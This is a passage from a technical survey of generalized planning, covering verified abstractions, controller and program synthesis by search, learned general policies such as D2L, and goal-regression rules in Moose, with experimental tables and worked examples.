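The verifier proved a program correct for all permitted starting states in 27 of the 31 problems when the programs were generated from two sample states, and in 29 when they were generated from five. The failures show why the proof is useful. In Hall-A, the programs generated from two, three and four samples always stopped but did not always reach the goal, and only the one from five samples was correct. In Childsnack, the sandwich domain, all four programs could get stuck or run forever. The high success rate applies only to problems simple enough for the decidable class.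 Delivery and Gripper were outside this class because their programs contained branches, and Miconic, in which a lift carries passengers, was outside it because its program had nested loops.

A proof of this kind applies only to the numerical problem. If the numbers are meant to describe a PDDL domain, we still have to check that the abstraction is sound. The example assumes that x and y are in separate towers. If x were above y, clearing y would also move x and change nx, so the action would not match its description.

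### Abstractions that are sound by construction

One can build an abstraction in a way that ensures it is sound, instead of proving it sound afterwards. The easiest case is a problem with many interchangeable objects, such as packages at one depot that must all go to the same shop.

*Generalized Planning via Abstraction* (Illanes and McIlraith, 2019) presents LOOM, a planner for such problems. Like Aranda, LOOM merges interchangeable objects, so loading a package has two possible outcomes, depending on whether any packages remain to be loaded. LOOM starts with an empty policy and extends it whenever it reaches a state the policy does not handle. It accepts an extension only if the enlarged policy passes a termination test based on Sieve. Illanes and McIlraith prove that any solution LOOM returns works for every problem that fits the general description, whatever the number of packages.

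In a construction domain, one policy solved all the test problems in under 6 minutes, while planning each from scratch took over 40. But in Logistics, using the policy was about a third slower than planning from scratch. For a problem about vehicles on a roundabout, LOOM found a policy that a person could prove would terminate, but LOOM's own termination test failed to show this.

Only the number of interchangeable objects can vary. LOOM can't generalize over arbitrary road networks, because the policy would have to search for a route and has no memory for the search. Illanes and McIlraith also describe how to derive a general problem automatically from one ordinary instance, using existing techniques for finding interchangeable objects. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* that Illanes and McIlraith did not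 prove this step sound.

Dong and colleagues provide such a proof for a class that they call proper baggable domains. A type of object is baggable if it meets two conditions:

- No predicate or action involves two objects of that type.
- The predicates that apply to the type fall into groups, and from each group exactly one fact is true of each object. A ball, for example, is always either in exactly one room or in exactly one gripper.

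Their program puts objects with the same properties and the same goal into a "bag" and introduces a counter for its size. The counters must be independent, because a QNP can't express a constraint between them. For instance, if each gripper carries at most one ball, counting carried balls by colour and busy grippers by battery level would give two sets of counters that always have the same total. The program therefore counts pairs of a ball and the gripper carrying it. A baggable domain is proper if its actions satisfy a further condition, which ensures that no action changes any counter by more than one.

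For these domains, Dong and colleagues prove that the abstraction is both sound and complete. Completeness means that every instance of the abstract problem also corresponds to a real instance. Given both properties, a plan solves the abstract problem exactly when its real counterpart solves every instance with the same bags, whatever their sizes. If the abstract problem has no solution, no plan built from these abstract actions can solve the whole class.

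Blocks are not baggable, because `on(x,y)` relates two of them, so the method can't handle the block towers used as examples throughout this field. Objects that are not baggable, such as rooms, must be the same in every instance.

The resulting problem is a bounded QNP, and no algorithm can decide in general whether one has a solution. Dong and colleagues wrote a solver that applies Sieve and then accepts any remaining simple loop that lowers some counter more often than it raises it. The solver was the bottleneck. The table gives averages over 20 instances for the last three domains.

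| Domain | Counters | Abstract actions | Time to abstract (seconds) | Result of solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper, two rooms | 4 | 6 | 0.01–0.02 | solved in 0.02 seconds |
| Gripper, three rooms | 13 | 24 | 0.07 | out of memory |
| Ferry, two ports | 3 | 6 | 0.01 | solved in 0.01 seconds |
| Ferry, six ports | 7 | 42 | 0.02 | out of memory |
| Logistics | 10 | 60 | 0.06 | no solution in 30 minutes |
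| Transport | 82 | 1,446 | 1.8 | no solution in 30 minutes |
| Nomystery | 50 | 3,655 | 6.7 | out of memory |
| Zenotravel | 102 | 6,164 | 5.7 | out of memory |

The instances of Nomystery, a delivery domain with limited fuel, have about 283 million possible actions on average, so abstracting them in under seven seconds is impressive. But a sound abstraction is of little use if no planner can solve it, and Nomystery exceeded the time limit. So did Elevators and Floortile, a domain in which robots paint a floor.

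### Abstractions proposed by language models

In *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Cui, Xia and colleagues (2026) give a language model a PDDL domain and a few training instances and ask it to write the QNP. The model first proposes features that either count the objects satisfying a formula or record whether any exist. It then uses these features to describe the initial state, the goal and the abstract actions.

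A debugging program tests the result in four steps. It checks whether the planner DSET can solve the QNP, whether the solution works on the abstract version of each training instance, whether real actions can carry it out, and whether they reach the real goal. When a step fails, the program reports the error to the model, which can try again up to ten times. Most of the errors it found were failures by DSET to solve the QNP.

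The researchers tested four models on seven domains, with four runs per domain and ten new instances per run. The table shows average coverage for GPT-5.2, which was the most successful model, and the best result among the other three (Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3).

| Domain | GPT-5.2 without debugging | GPT-5.2 with debugging | Best other model with debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper delivery | 70% | 100% | 50% |
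| Stacking by weight | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Ferry | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Gripper | 0% | 85% | 30% |
| Miconic | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Spanner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forest | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Debugging made a large difference, but it tests the abstraction only on training instances. Cui, Xia and colleagues state that they can't guarantee that the abstractions are correct, and they did not use a solver to look for a proof that the abstractions are sound for the whole class of problems.

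In Forest, a hiker crosses a grid to reach a goal, and the abstraction needs the distance between two cells. The researchers' feature logic can't express this distance, so a stronger model would not help unless they changed the format. In Spanner, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the end. GPT-5.2 consistently proposed walking to the next spanner as an abstract action. This may take several steps, but the format allows only one real action for each abstract action. The model's proposals also often allowed the agent to walk back.

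Fang and colleagues proved a program correct for a problem called Spanner, but they started from a version already written in terms of numbers.

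## Programs found by search on a handful of instances

Fang and colleagues verified programs that an existing system had generated from a few sample states. Such methods search for one short program or controller that solves a few given instances. The hope is that it will also solve the rest of the class.

### A controller as the answer to a planning problem

Bonet, Palacios and Geffner (2009), in *Automatic Derivation of Memoryless Policies and Finite-State Controllers Using Classical Planners*, let an ordinary planner do the searching. In their opening example, a robot stands in one of the two leftmost cells of a row of five. It has to visit the right end, marked B, and then return to the left end, marked A. It can see a mark only from inside the marked cell. A controller with two control states is enough:

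| Control state | Observation | Action | Next control state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | A | right | q0 |
| q0 | no mark | right | q0 |
| q0 | B | left | q1 |
| q1 | no mark | left | q1 |

Each row of the table is a rule. To find the right rules, Bonet and colleagues turn every possible rule into a planning action that has an effect only if the robot's observation and control state match the rule. The planner then looks for a fixed sequence of these actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting cell.

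In the example, eight actions are enough, not counting the bookkeeping that updates the observation. The rule for A in q0 moves the robot from cell 1 to cell 2 and does nothing if the robot is already in cell 2, so it ends up in cell 2 either way. Three uses of the rule for "no mark" in q0 take it to cell 5. The rule for B takes it back to cell 4 and switches to q1, and three uses of the last rule take it to cell 1. The controller consists of the four different rules in this sequence.

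The sequence may not contain two rules that respond differently to the same observation in the same control state. Bonet and colleagues prove that any sequence satisfying this condition gives a controller that solves the original problem. Conversely, if some controller with the chosen number of control states solves the problem, a suitable sequence exists. Here, a controller solves a problem if every run reaches a goal state, even if the run does not stop there.

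The proof covers only the row of five cells. But the same controller works in a row of any length, and even when the robot's movements are unreliable, because its rules refer only to the two marks.

Deciding whether a finite set of problems has a common plan is EXPSPACE-complete only when the problems are written in a compact notation such as PDDL. Hu and De Giacomo prove that it is PSPACE-complete when the input lists every state explicitly. Polynomial memory is enough because a search through the N problems combined needs to store only the current state of each problem, about N² bits for which pairs have produced the same observations, and N bits for which problems are finished. The question is also at least as hard as asking whether N finite automata accept a common word, which was already known to be PSPACE-complete, because each automaton can be treated as a planning problem whose actions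 are the letters and whose agent receives no observations.

These results put no limit on the size of the plan, which may be a huge branching tree. Limiting the number of control states favours compact plans with loops. Hu and De Giacomo later presented a sound and complete solver for controllers of limited size in *A Generic Technique for Synthesizing Bounded Finite-State Controllers*.

### Programs with numbered lines

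A planning program is a numbered list of instructions. An instruction is a planning action, a conditional goto that jumps to another line if some condition is false, or "end". Segovia, Jiménez and Jonsson (2016), in *Generalized Planning With Procedural Domain Control Knowledge*, give this program for reaching the corner (0,0) of a grid from any cell:

```
0. decrease x by 1
1. go to line 0 unless x = 0
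2. decrease y by 1
3. go to line 2 unless y = 0
4. end
```

An ordinary planner can find such a program if the planning problem also keeps track of the current line number and the contents of each line. Every possible instruction becomes two planning actions. One writes the instruction on the current line, if that line is empty. The other executes the instruction, if the line already contains it. For a robot that starts at x = 2 and y = 1, the planner's solution goes like this:

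- Write line 0 and execute it, which makes x = 1.
- Write line 1 and execute it. Since x is not 0, the program jumps back to line 0.
- Execute line 0 again, which makes x = 0, then line 1, which now leads on to line 2.
- Write and execute lines 2 and 3, which makes y = 0.
- Write "end" on line 4 and execute it.

The planner can execute "end" only if the goal holds. This loads the next instance and returns to line 0. The planner can't change a line once it has written it, so on a second instance, starting at x = 4 and y = 3, it can only execute the lines already there. If the program fails on this instance, the planner has to backtrack and write something else.

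The number of possible programs grows exponentially with the number of lines. Segovia and colleagues therefore split some tasks into procedures. They first have the planner find a program for each subtask, from instances of that subtask alone, and then let the main program call these programs. They gave the planner an hour and 4 gigabytes of memory:

| Task | Single program | With procedures |
|---|---|---|
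| Unstack blocks until a green one appears | 6 lines, 85 seconds | 7 lines, 4 seconds |
| Compute a Fibonacci number | 5 lines, 3,570 seconds | 6 lines, 179 seconds |
| Move balls to another room (Gripper) | 4 lines, 1 second | 9 lines, 4 seconds |
| Sort a list | out of memory | 8 lines, 30 seconds |
| Visit the four corners of a grid (Hall-A) | out of memory | 23 lines, 18 seconds |
| Go to a given cell of a grid | out of memory | 12 lines, 1,244 seconds |

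For sorting, the procedure finds the smallest element in the rest of the list, and the main program calls it once for each position. Procedures can also call themselves. Given a single example tree, the planner took 165 seconds to find a recursive six-line program that visits every node of a binary tree.

However, someone has to choose the subtasks, which is a large part of the work in a task like sorting. Segovia and colleagues also note that Hu and De Giacomo's solver found controllers for the block, ball and corner tasks in a fraction of a second. That solver had the advantage of hand-picked branching conditions, whereas a planning program could branch on any fact.

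### Pointers instead of objects

An ordinary planner needs a separate fact for every value that a variable can take, and often a separate action for every combination of objects. A list of six elements has 15 swaps, while a list of 1,000 has 499,500. The planning problem therefore grows quickly with the size of the instances, even if the program that solves them is short.

In *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search*, Segovia-Aguas and colleagues avoid this with pointers, which are variables that hold the position of an object. Programs can increase or decrease a pointer, copy one pointer to another, or compare two pointers or the values they point to. Planning actions also take pointers as arguments, as in "swap the elements at i and j". After each pointer instruction, two flags record whether its result was zero and whether it was positive, and gotos can test only these flags.

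The number of possible instructions now depends on how many pointers there are and how many arguments the predicates and actions take, not on the number of objects. For sorting with two pointers, there are twelve instructions besides gotos, however long the list is.

The 2021 version of the method found this program for reversing a list. Positions start at 0, and so does the pointer i.

```
0. set j to the last position
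1. swap the elements at i and j
2. decrease j by 1
3. increase i by 1
4. compare j with i
5. go to line 1 unless j < i
6. end
```

On the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it makes two passes:

| Pass | i and j at the swap | List after the swap | i and j after line 3 | Result of line 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 3 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 1 and 2 | back to line 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2 and 1 | on to "end" |

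### Filling in an unfinished program

The search algorithm, Best-First Generalized Planning (BFGP), starts with a program whose lines are all empty except for the final "end". The user sets the number of lines and pointers. BFGP runs each unfinished program on every sample instance until the run reaches an empty line. It then takes the furthest empty line that any run has reached and makes one new program for each instruction that could go there. Because it fills only this line, it never generates the same program twice.

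BFGP runs each new program on all the samples. If the program solves them all, the search ends. If it fails on any of them, BFGP discards it, which is safe because the failed run never reached an empty line, so filling in the remaining lines could not change that run. BFGP puts all other programs in a queue and continues with the one that has the best score.

Segovia-Aguas and colleagues tried nine scores. Some depend only on the text of the program, such as the number of empty lines or nested loops. Others depend on what happened when the program ran. The most successful one is the sum of the squared differences between the values a program has produced and those in the goal. For reversing 1, 2, 3, 4, an empty program scores 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. With lines 0 and 1 in place, the list is 4, 2, 3, 1 and the score falls to 2, so BFGP would soon return to this program.

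For facts that are true or false, the same score counts the goals that do not yet hold, which is less informative. In Gripper, the score improves only when the robot drops a ball in the other room, not when it picks one up. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are cruder than the heuristics of modern classical planners.

### Which programs it finds

In the 2023 experiments, BFGP received ten instances of each task and had an hour to find a program. It solved every task with only one of the nine scores, the squared difference. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues then ran the resulting programs on much larger instances, and every program solved them.

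| Task | Lines | Search time (seconds) | Largest sample | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit every cell of a grid | 8 | 3 | 11 × 11 | 61 × 61 |
| Gripper | 8 | 10 | 11 balls | 1,011 balls |
| Triangular numbers | 6 | 15 | 11th | 44,720th |
| Find the smallest element | 7 | 17 | 11 elements | 11,100 elements |
| Count a value in a list | 6 | 34 | 11 elements | 11,100 elements |
| Fibonacci numbers | 7 | 206 | 11th | 43rd |
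| Reverse a list | 7 | 690 | 11 elements | 11,100 elements |
| Go to a cell in a corridor | 8 | 970 | 12 cells | 1,011 cells |
| Sort a list | 11 | 2,693 | 11 elements | 111 elements |

Breaking ties by the number of nested loops reduced the average search time from 515 to 464 seconds. With this improvement, BFGP needed 55 seconds for Fibonacci numbers, compared with 3,570 for the older method that relies on an ordinary planner. The older method was faster on Gripper, triangular numbers and reversing, but it was tested on easier versions of these tasks, while BFGP also had to work out which objects the pointers should refer to.

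Small changes to the set-up can greatly affect both the search time and the program found. In 2021, Segovia-Aguas and colleagues gave BFGP a fixed pointer to the end of the list, and it found the efficient reversing program shown above in 1.4 seconds. Without that pointer, the 2023 version took over 11 minutes and found a program whose running time grows with the square of the list's length. When they started one pointer at the last element, BFGP found a six-line program in under a second.

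BFGP still can't find longer programs, because the number of programs it may have to consider grows exponentially with the number of lines. For seven harder tasks, Segovia-Aguas and colleagues had to write the programs by hand. These needed 14 lines for Spanner, 20 for Miconic, and 43 for Satellite, in which satellites photograph a list of targets. All seven passed their tests, so the language can express these solutions even though BFGP couldn't find them within its limits.

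These programs may also run actions whose preconditions do not hold, because such actions have no effect in this model. The handwritten program for putting all blocks on the table relies on this. It goes through every pair of blocks, trying to unstack one from the other, and repeats the pass once for each block. With 31 blocks, it makes almost 30,000 attempts. Removing the attempts that do nothing leaves an ordinary valid plan, but the program itself doesn't meet the stricter definition of correctness, which requires every action to be applicable.

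### What a successful search proves

Any program BFGP returns ends in a goal state on every sample instance, but this doesn't guarantee that it solves other instances. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues also prove that BFGP always terminates and that, given enough time and memory, it finds a program whenever one exists within the chosen number of lines and pointers.

A failed search can therefore prove more than a successful one. Any program that solves the whole class must also solve the samples, so if BFGP exhausts the programs of a given size without finding one that solves the samples, no program of that size solves the class.

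The reversing program shows how narrow the guarantee from a successful search is. The samples were lists of 2 to 21 elements. The 2023 definition lets a pointer refer only to an existing object, so on a one-element list both pointers stay at 0, j never falls below i, and the program never ends.

*Generalized Planning with Positive and Negative Examples* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson, 2019) describes a more serious failure. A robot has to paint every other cell of a corridor, starting with the leftmost. If the only sample is a two-cell corridor, "paint, move, move" solves it, but in a longer corridor this plan paints only the first cell. Adding a six-cell corridor to the sample rules the plan out, because three of its cells must be painted.

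Larger samples help because a program without a loop can execute at most one action per line. If an instance needs more actions than the program has lines, the program must contain a loop to solve it. The loop can still be wrong, as with the Hall-A programs that Fang and colleagues generated from two, three and four samples. Segovia and colleagues describe choosing suitable samples as an open problem.

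### Examples the program must not solve

The six-cell corridor leaves two possible plans, one that repeats "paint, move, move" at least once and one that repeats it any number of times, including zero. To exclude the second, Segovia-Aguas and colleagues add a negative example, an instance that the program must fail to solve. Here it is a one-cell corridor in which the goal requires no paint, which the second plan would solve by repeating the loop zero times.

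A negative example is an instance that some sequence of actions can solve but the intended program should not. The planner has to show that the program fails on it. To detect an endless run, the planner stores a copy of the current state and line number at some point, and later checks whether the program has returned to the same state and line at once.

Segovia-Aguas and colleagues generated programs from almost 100 random sets of up to five instances, then tested them on new instances. The table gives the share of positive test instances that the programs solved.

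| Task | Positive examples only | With negative examples, no loop detection | With negative examples and loop detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a green block | 69% | 60% | 81% |
| Gripper | 42% | 62% | 35% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 18% | 22% | no program found |
| Visit every element of a list | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Negative examples helped in some cases and hurt in others. The results with negative examples for painting corridors and for triangular numbers are the same figures in a different order, which looks like a copying error. The low percentages are more striking than the differences between the columns. Visiting every element of a list needs only a very short loop, yet most programs that fitted a few random samples failed on most new lists.

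These programs always produce the same result from the same start. If we know the correct final list for a starting list, a positive example already excludes every other result, so a negative example with the same start adds nothing. Negative examples are more useful when the goal leaves part of the outcome open, or when it is easier to recognise a wrong result than to specify the right one.

### Testing on larger instances

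Large tests are usually practical because the program only has to run. The 2021 reversing program took 2.7 seconds to reverse 50 lists of up to 50,000 elements. Checking for endless loops at the same time took 38 seconds and over 5 gigabytes of memory, because the checker had to store the states the program had reached. The slower 2023 program ran out of memory with this check.

Tests on large instances are good at catching programs that fit only small samples, such as the plan that paints a single cell, but they can't catch failures on instances smaller than the samples. The lists in the 2021 test had at least 1,000 elements, so the test could not have revealed a failure on a one-element list. A solver-based proof, like those of Fang and colleagues, would have to cover that case too, unless the description of the class excluded it.

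## Rules learned from small instances

The policy for clearing a block x needs only the features H (the hand holds a block) and n (the number of blocks above x). People often have to supply such features. Some systems instead learn the features and the rules together, from instances so small that a computer can list every state. The learned rules are often short enough for a person to read and prove correct for the whole class.

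### Features from a grammar

Bonet, Francès and Geffner (2018), in *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans*, build candidate features with a description logic, a formal language for defining sets of objects. A concept is a set of objects, such as the clear blocks. A role is a set of pairs, such as all pairs in which one block rests on another. The predicates of the planning domain supply the first concepts and roles, and a grammar combines them:

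| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬C | the objects that are not in C |
| C ⊓ D | the objects in both C and D |
| ∃R.C | the objects that R links to at least one object in C |
| ∀R.C | the objects that R links only to objects in C |
| R⁺ | the pairs that a chain of one or more R steps connects |
| R⁻¹ | R with every pair reversed |

For example, ∃on⁺.{x} is the set of blocks somewhere above x. The feature n is the size of this set. A set that never has more than one member in the training states gives a true-or-false feature. The grammar also produces distances, such as the number of steps from an agent's cell to the nearest reward through unblocked cells.

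Each feature has a complexity, roughly the number of symbols in its definition, so n has complexity 4. With a complexity limit of 8, the grammar produced between 130 and 657 features for each of the four problems that Bonet and colleagues tried. They sampled several hundred transitions, which are pairs of states where one action leads from the first to the second. A Weighted Max-SAT solver then selected the features with the lowest total complexity that satisfied a set of logical constraints. The result is a QNP abstraction, which a FOND planner turns into a policy.

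This approach worked for clearing a block, putting one block on another, solving Gripper, and collecting rewards on a grid, with one to three training instances each. The solver ensures only that the abstraction is sound for the sampled transitions. Someone still has to show that it is sound for the whole class, for example with the verification methods described earlier.

### Choosing the features and the moves together

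Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, learn the policy directly, without a QNP. Their system, D2L, lists every reachable state of a few small instances. The solver then decides which transitions are "good", meaning that the policy allows them, and which features to use. Its choices must satisfy five constraints:

- Every state that is neither a goal nor a dead end has at least one good transition.
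- No good transition leads to a dead end.
- Every state from which the goal is reachable has a whole number as its label, and every good transition leads to a state with a lower label.
- The selected features distinguish goal states from all others.
- If two transitions look the same in terms of the selected features, either both are good or neither is.

The first three constraints make the policy closed, safe and acyclic on the training instances. By Bonet and Geffner's theorem, a policy solves a class if and only if it has these three properties on every instance in the class. Without them, it could stop too early, enter a dead end or run forever.

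Acyclicity is the hardest condition to enforce because it concerns whole runs, not single transitions. The labels enforce it because they are whole numbers that fall at each step and can't go below zero. D2L allows labels up to twice the shortest distance to the goal, so the policy may take detours. Detours are needed because many domains have no compact policy that always takes the shortest route.

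Among the choices that satisfy the constraints, the solver picks the one whose features have the lowest total complexity, because simple features are more likely to work on new instances.

### A learned policy, read aloud

In Gripper, a robot with two grippers must move balls from room A to room B. D2L learned the following policy from one instance with four balls. c is the number of balls the robot is carrying, and b is the number of balls not yet in room B, including any it is carrying. All four rules also require b > 0.

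| Condition | Required change | In words |
|---|---|---|
| robot in A, c = 0 | c increases | If you are in room A with nothing in your grippers, pick up a ball. |
| robot in A, c > 0 | robot moves to B | If you are in room A with a ball, go to room B. |
| robot in B, c > 0 | c and b decrease | If you are in room B with a ball, drop it. |
| robot in B, c = 0 | robot moves to A | If you are in room B with nothing in your grippers, go back to room A. |

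The robot carries one ball at a time even though it has two grippers, a detour that the labels allow. It needs 15 actions to move four balls out of room A, while carrying two balls per trip would take 11.

D2L found policies for nine problems:

| Problem | Largest training instance | Candidate features | Learning time (seconds) | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a block | 5 blocks | 532 | 6 | 3 |
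| Put one block on another | 5 blocks | 1,412 | 33 | 7 |
| Gripper | 4 balls | 835 | 2 | 4 |
| Collect rewards | 5 × 5 grid | 514 | 2 | 2 |
| Deliver packages | 4 × 4 grid | 1,373 | 3,071 | 6 |
| Visit every cell | 3 × 3 grid | 188 | 3 | 1 |
| Spanner | 6 locations, 10 spanners | 764 | 32 | 2 |
| Miconic (lift) | 4 passengers, 7 floors | 1,073 | 41 | 5 |
| Blocksworld, any goal arrangement | 5 blocks | 1,896 | 80 | 1 |

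The single Blocksworld rule allows four kinds of change. Together they amount to the familiar strategy of moving misplaced blocks to the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. Francès and colleagues tested the rule on 100 instances with 10 to 30 blocks, and it solved them all. The other policies also solved test instances much larger than their training instances.

### From the sample to the whole class

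Francès and colleagues prove that a learned policy solves every training instance from any reachable state that is not a dead end. This guarantee covers only the training instances, but it is stronger than what running the policy once on each would show. They also prove that if a suitable policy exists over the candidate features, the solver will find it, provided the limit on the labels is high enough. Their experiments limited labels to twice the shortest distance to the goal, so a failed search there would not rule out policies that take longer routes.

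For the infinite classes, they wrote proofs by hand. The proof for Gripper uses a list of four numbers:

1. the number of balls lying in room A;
2. the number of balls the robot holds while it is in room A;
3. the number of balls the robot holds while it is in room B;
4. 1 if the robot is in room B, and 0 if it is in room A.

Every move that the policy allows lowers one of these numbers without raising any number before it in the list. Picking up a ball lowers the first, going to room B lowers the second, dropping a ball lowers the third, and going back lowers the fourth. As with a loop inside a loop, the moves can't continue forever. The policy also has a possible move in every state that is not a goal, and Gripper has no dead ends. The robot therefore stops only when all the balls are in room B, however many there are.

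Francès and colleagues give proofs of this kind for eight of the nine problems. The exception is Spanner, which has dead ends because the agent can't walk back for a spanner it has left behind. They argue informally that the policy avoids dead ends because it never leaves a location where a spanner remains. The missing step in the proof seems short. A state is a dead end only if there are fewer usable spanners, in hand or still within reach, than loose nuts. Picking up a spanner doesn't change either number, tightening a nut lowers both by one, and walking doesn't change either because the agent leaves a location only when no spanners remain there.

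These proofs depend on the exact actions in the domain. In an empty location, the Spanner policy allows any action that changes neither the number of loose nuts nor the number of objects not held. The only such action is walking forward. If the domain also had a "do nothing" action, the same rule would allow the agent to wait forever.

### Learning from example plans

D2L must list every state of its training instances, so they have to be tiny. In their 2025 method, Bonet and Geffner start from plans found by an ordinary planner, which can handle much larger instances. The method works as follows:

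1. The planner solves one training instance, and every step of its plan becomes a good transition.
2. A greedy algorithm selects cheap features so that every good transition changes at least one of them and differs from every known bad transition in how it changes them. The good transitions then become rules.
3. The program runs these rules. If a run gets stuck, the planner supplies a good transition to continue from there. If a run enters a dead end, its last step becomes a bad transition. The program then selects features again.
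4. Once the rules solve this instance, the program tests them on the rest of the training set. If they fail, it starts again from a different instance or from several at once.

The greedy algorithm also considers only features that guarantee termination. The Gripper policy above is an example. No rule raises b, so b can change only finitely often. After its last change, only the rule for picking up a ball can still change c, and it raises c. Since c can't exceed the number of balls, it must stop changing too. From then on, the robot can change rooms at most once, because it goes to room A only when c is zero and to room B only when c is positive. Every rule changes one of these features, so the run must end.

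Bonet and Geffner call policies of this kind stratified. They prove that a stratified policy terminates on every instance, whatever its features measure. Their test accepts slightly fewer policies than Sieve, but it runs in polynomial time, while Sieve can take time exponential in the number of features. The method therefore guarantees acyclicity, one of the three properties in the theorem, for the whole class, but checks the other two only by running the policy on the training instances.

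The method found policies in 20 of 34 domains, and in 14 of them it needed plans from only one instance at a time. Its pools had up to 262,509 candidate features, compared with at most about 2,000 for D2L. Its Blocksworld training instances had ten blocks and millions of reachable states. It took less than ten minutes in 13 domains and almost eight hours in the slowest, Sokoban with one stone on a 7 × 7 grid. The resulting Sokoban policy has 50 rules and solves the eight training instances, but Bonet and Geffner describe it as highly overfitted.

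In three of the 14 unsolved domains, the program ran out of time. In the other 11, it found a good transition that changed none of the candidate features. Bonet and Geffner believe that raising the cost limit would usually not help, because the grammar is no more expressive than first-order logic with two variables and counting. One of the 11 domains is the full version of Logistics, where packages travel between cities. The grammar can't express whether a package is already in its destination city, because that would require following one path from the package through its current location and another through its destination, then checking that both lead to the same city.

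### Sketches and width

A policy needs a rule for every step, even where a short search would find the right actions. A policy sketch has rules of the same form, but each rule describes a subgoal that may take many actions to reach. For deliveries, one rule could be "if the truck is empty, get a package on board", and another "if the truck is carrying a package, reduce the number of undelivered packages". Neither rule mentions routes or distances, because a search finds the actions that reach each subgoal.

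The search is usually Iterated Width, or IW(k), a breadth-first search that keeps a state only if it contains some combination of at most k facts that no earlier state contained. IW(1) keeps a state only if at least one of its facts is new. If there are N possible facts, IW(1) therefore keeps at most N states besides the first, however many states the instance has. For IW(2) the limit is roughly N².

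The width of a planning problem is roughly the smallest k for which IW(k) is sure to find the goal. The width of a sketch in a given state is the smallest k for which IW(k) reaches a state that satisfies one of the sketch's rules. An ordinary policy has width 0, because its next state is always one action away.

In the delivery example, a single IW(1) search can reach a package and pick it up, because entering a new cell or holding the package for the first time makes a new fact true. It generally can't carry the package back through cells it has already visited, because those states contain no new facts, but a new search that starts with the package on board can. With the two sketch rules, delivering n packages therefore requires 2n searches, whatever the size of the grid.

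Bonet and Geffner used width to test how well their learned policies work on larger instances. If a policy had no next step, they treated it as a sketch and let a search of width at most 2 find one. With this help, the policies solved all the test instances in 13 of 14 domains. Ten of these never required the search, while Blocksworld and two versions of the sliding-tile puzzle sometimes did.

The Blocksworld policy solved all five of its training instances, which had ten blocks each, but it had gaps on instances with 20 to 45 blocks. It is therefore not correct for the whole class, although it solved every test instance with search. The Childsnack policy solved only 42% of the test instances even with search.

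### Searching ahead with abstracted width

In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) use IW(1) to list states that the agent can reach at each step, and a neural network to select one as the next subgoal to jump to. Two problems had made this approach impractical for large instances.

IW(1) has too many facts to consider when predicates relate several objects. With 488 blocks, the largest number tested, there are 237,656 possible facts of the form "this block is on that block". Abstracted IW(1) replaces all but one of the objects in a fact with their types. It treats `on(b1,b2)` as two simpler facts, "b1 is on some block" and "some block is on b2", and counts the original fact as new if either of these is new. This leaves 976 facts about blocks resting on each other. Facts mentioned in the goal keep all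 their objects.

The other problem was that the network had to process each proposed state separately and in full. The new encoding describes the current state once and adds only the facts that each proposed state gains or loses. The network can then score all the proposals in one pass. Models that had needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory could train with at most 4.

The combination mattered more than either change alone. The table shows how many of the 900 instances from the 2023 planning competition's learning track each version solved:

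| Search | States encoded separately | States encoded together |
|---|---|---|
| IW(1) | 463 | 529 |
| Abstracted IW(1) | 457 | 668 |

LAMA, a strong classical planner, solved 586. The best earlier learning method in the comparison solved 589, although with less time and memory.

The combined version solved 88 of 90 instances of Satellite and 67 of 90 of Rovers, two domains for which Bonet and Geffner's method had found no policy. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the lookahead, because the network doesn't need features that describe the steps inside a jump. The method still did badly in puzzle-like domains, solving 13 of 90 instances in Sokoban and none in Floortile.

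These results are all coverage on test instances, and Aichmüller and colleagues do not prove any of the policies correct. Abstracted IW(1) also loses ordinary IW(1)'s guarantee of solving every problem of width 1.

### Rules from goals, worked backwards

*Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* presents Moose, a planner that learns rules without a feature grammar. Moose takes the goals of a training instance one at a time, finds a shortest plan for each, and uses regression to work out which facts each plan needed. The verification methods described earlier also use regression.

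Suppose a cake is in the backyard and should be in the kitchen, where a robot and a dog are. The shortest plan is:

```
move(kitchen, backyard)
pickUp(cake, backyard)
move(backyard, kitchen)
putDown(cake, kitchen)
```

To regress a set of facts g through an action a, Moose removes the facts that a adds and inserts the facts that a requires:

$$regr(g,a) = (g \setminus add(a)) \cup pre(a).$$

This is allowed only if a adds something in g and deletes nothing in g. Here g starts as {at(cake, kitchen)}, and the last action is putDown(cake, kitchen). This action adds the goal fact, so Moose removes it. The action requires the robot to be in the kitchen and to be holding the cake, so the result is

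{atRobot(kitchen), holding(cake)}.

The dog doesn't appear in the result because the plan never depended on it. Moose then replaces the objects with variables, which gives the first rule in the table below. Regressing through the other three actions gives three more rules:

| Condition on the state | Goal not yet achieved | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| robot at L, holding X | X at L | put down X |
| robot at M, holding X | X at L | move to L, put down X |
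| robot at M, X at M, hand free | X at L | pick up X, move to L, put down X |
| robot at L, X at M, hand free | X at L | move to M, pick up X, move to L, put down X |

To solve a new instance, Moose repeatedly looks for a rule whose condition holds and carries out all of that rule's actions. It tries the rules with the fewest actions first, so a robot that is already holding something delivers it before fetching anything else. Each condition is in effect a database query, and Moose uses SQLite, an ordinary database system, to find matching objects.

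These four rules do not cover every case. In the example, the robot started in the kitchen, which was also the cake's destination, so the fourth rule applies only if the robot is already at the destination. If the robot were in a garage, no rule would match. A second training example in which the robot starts away from the destination would supply the missing rule.

### When the rules are enough

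Moose's designers prove that some finite training set produces rules that solve every instance in a class, under two conditions:

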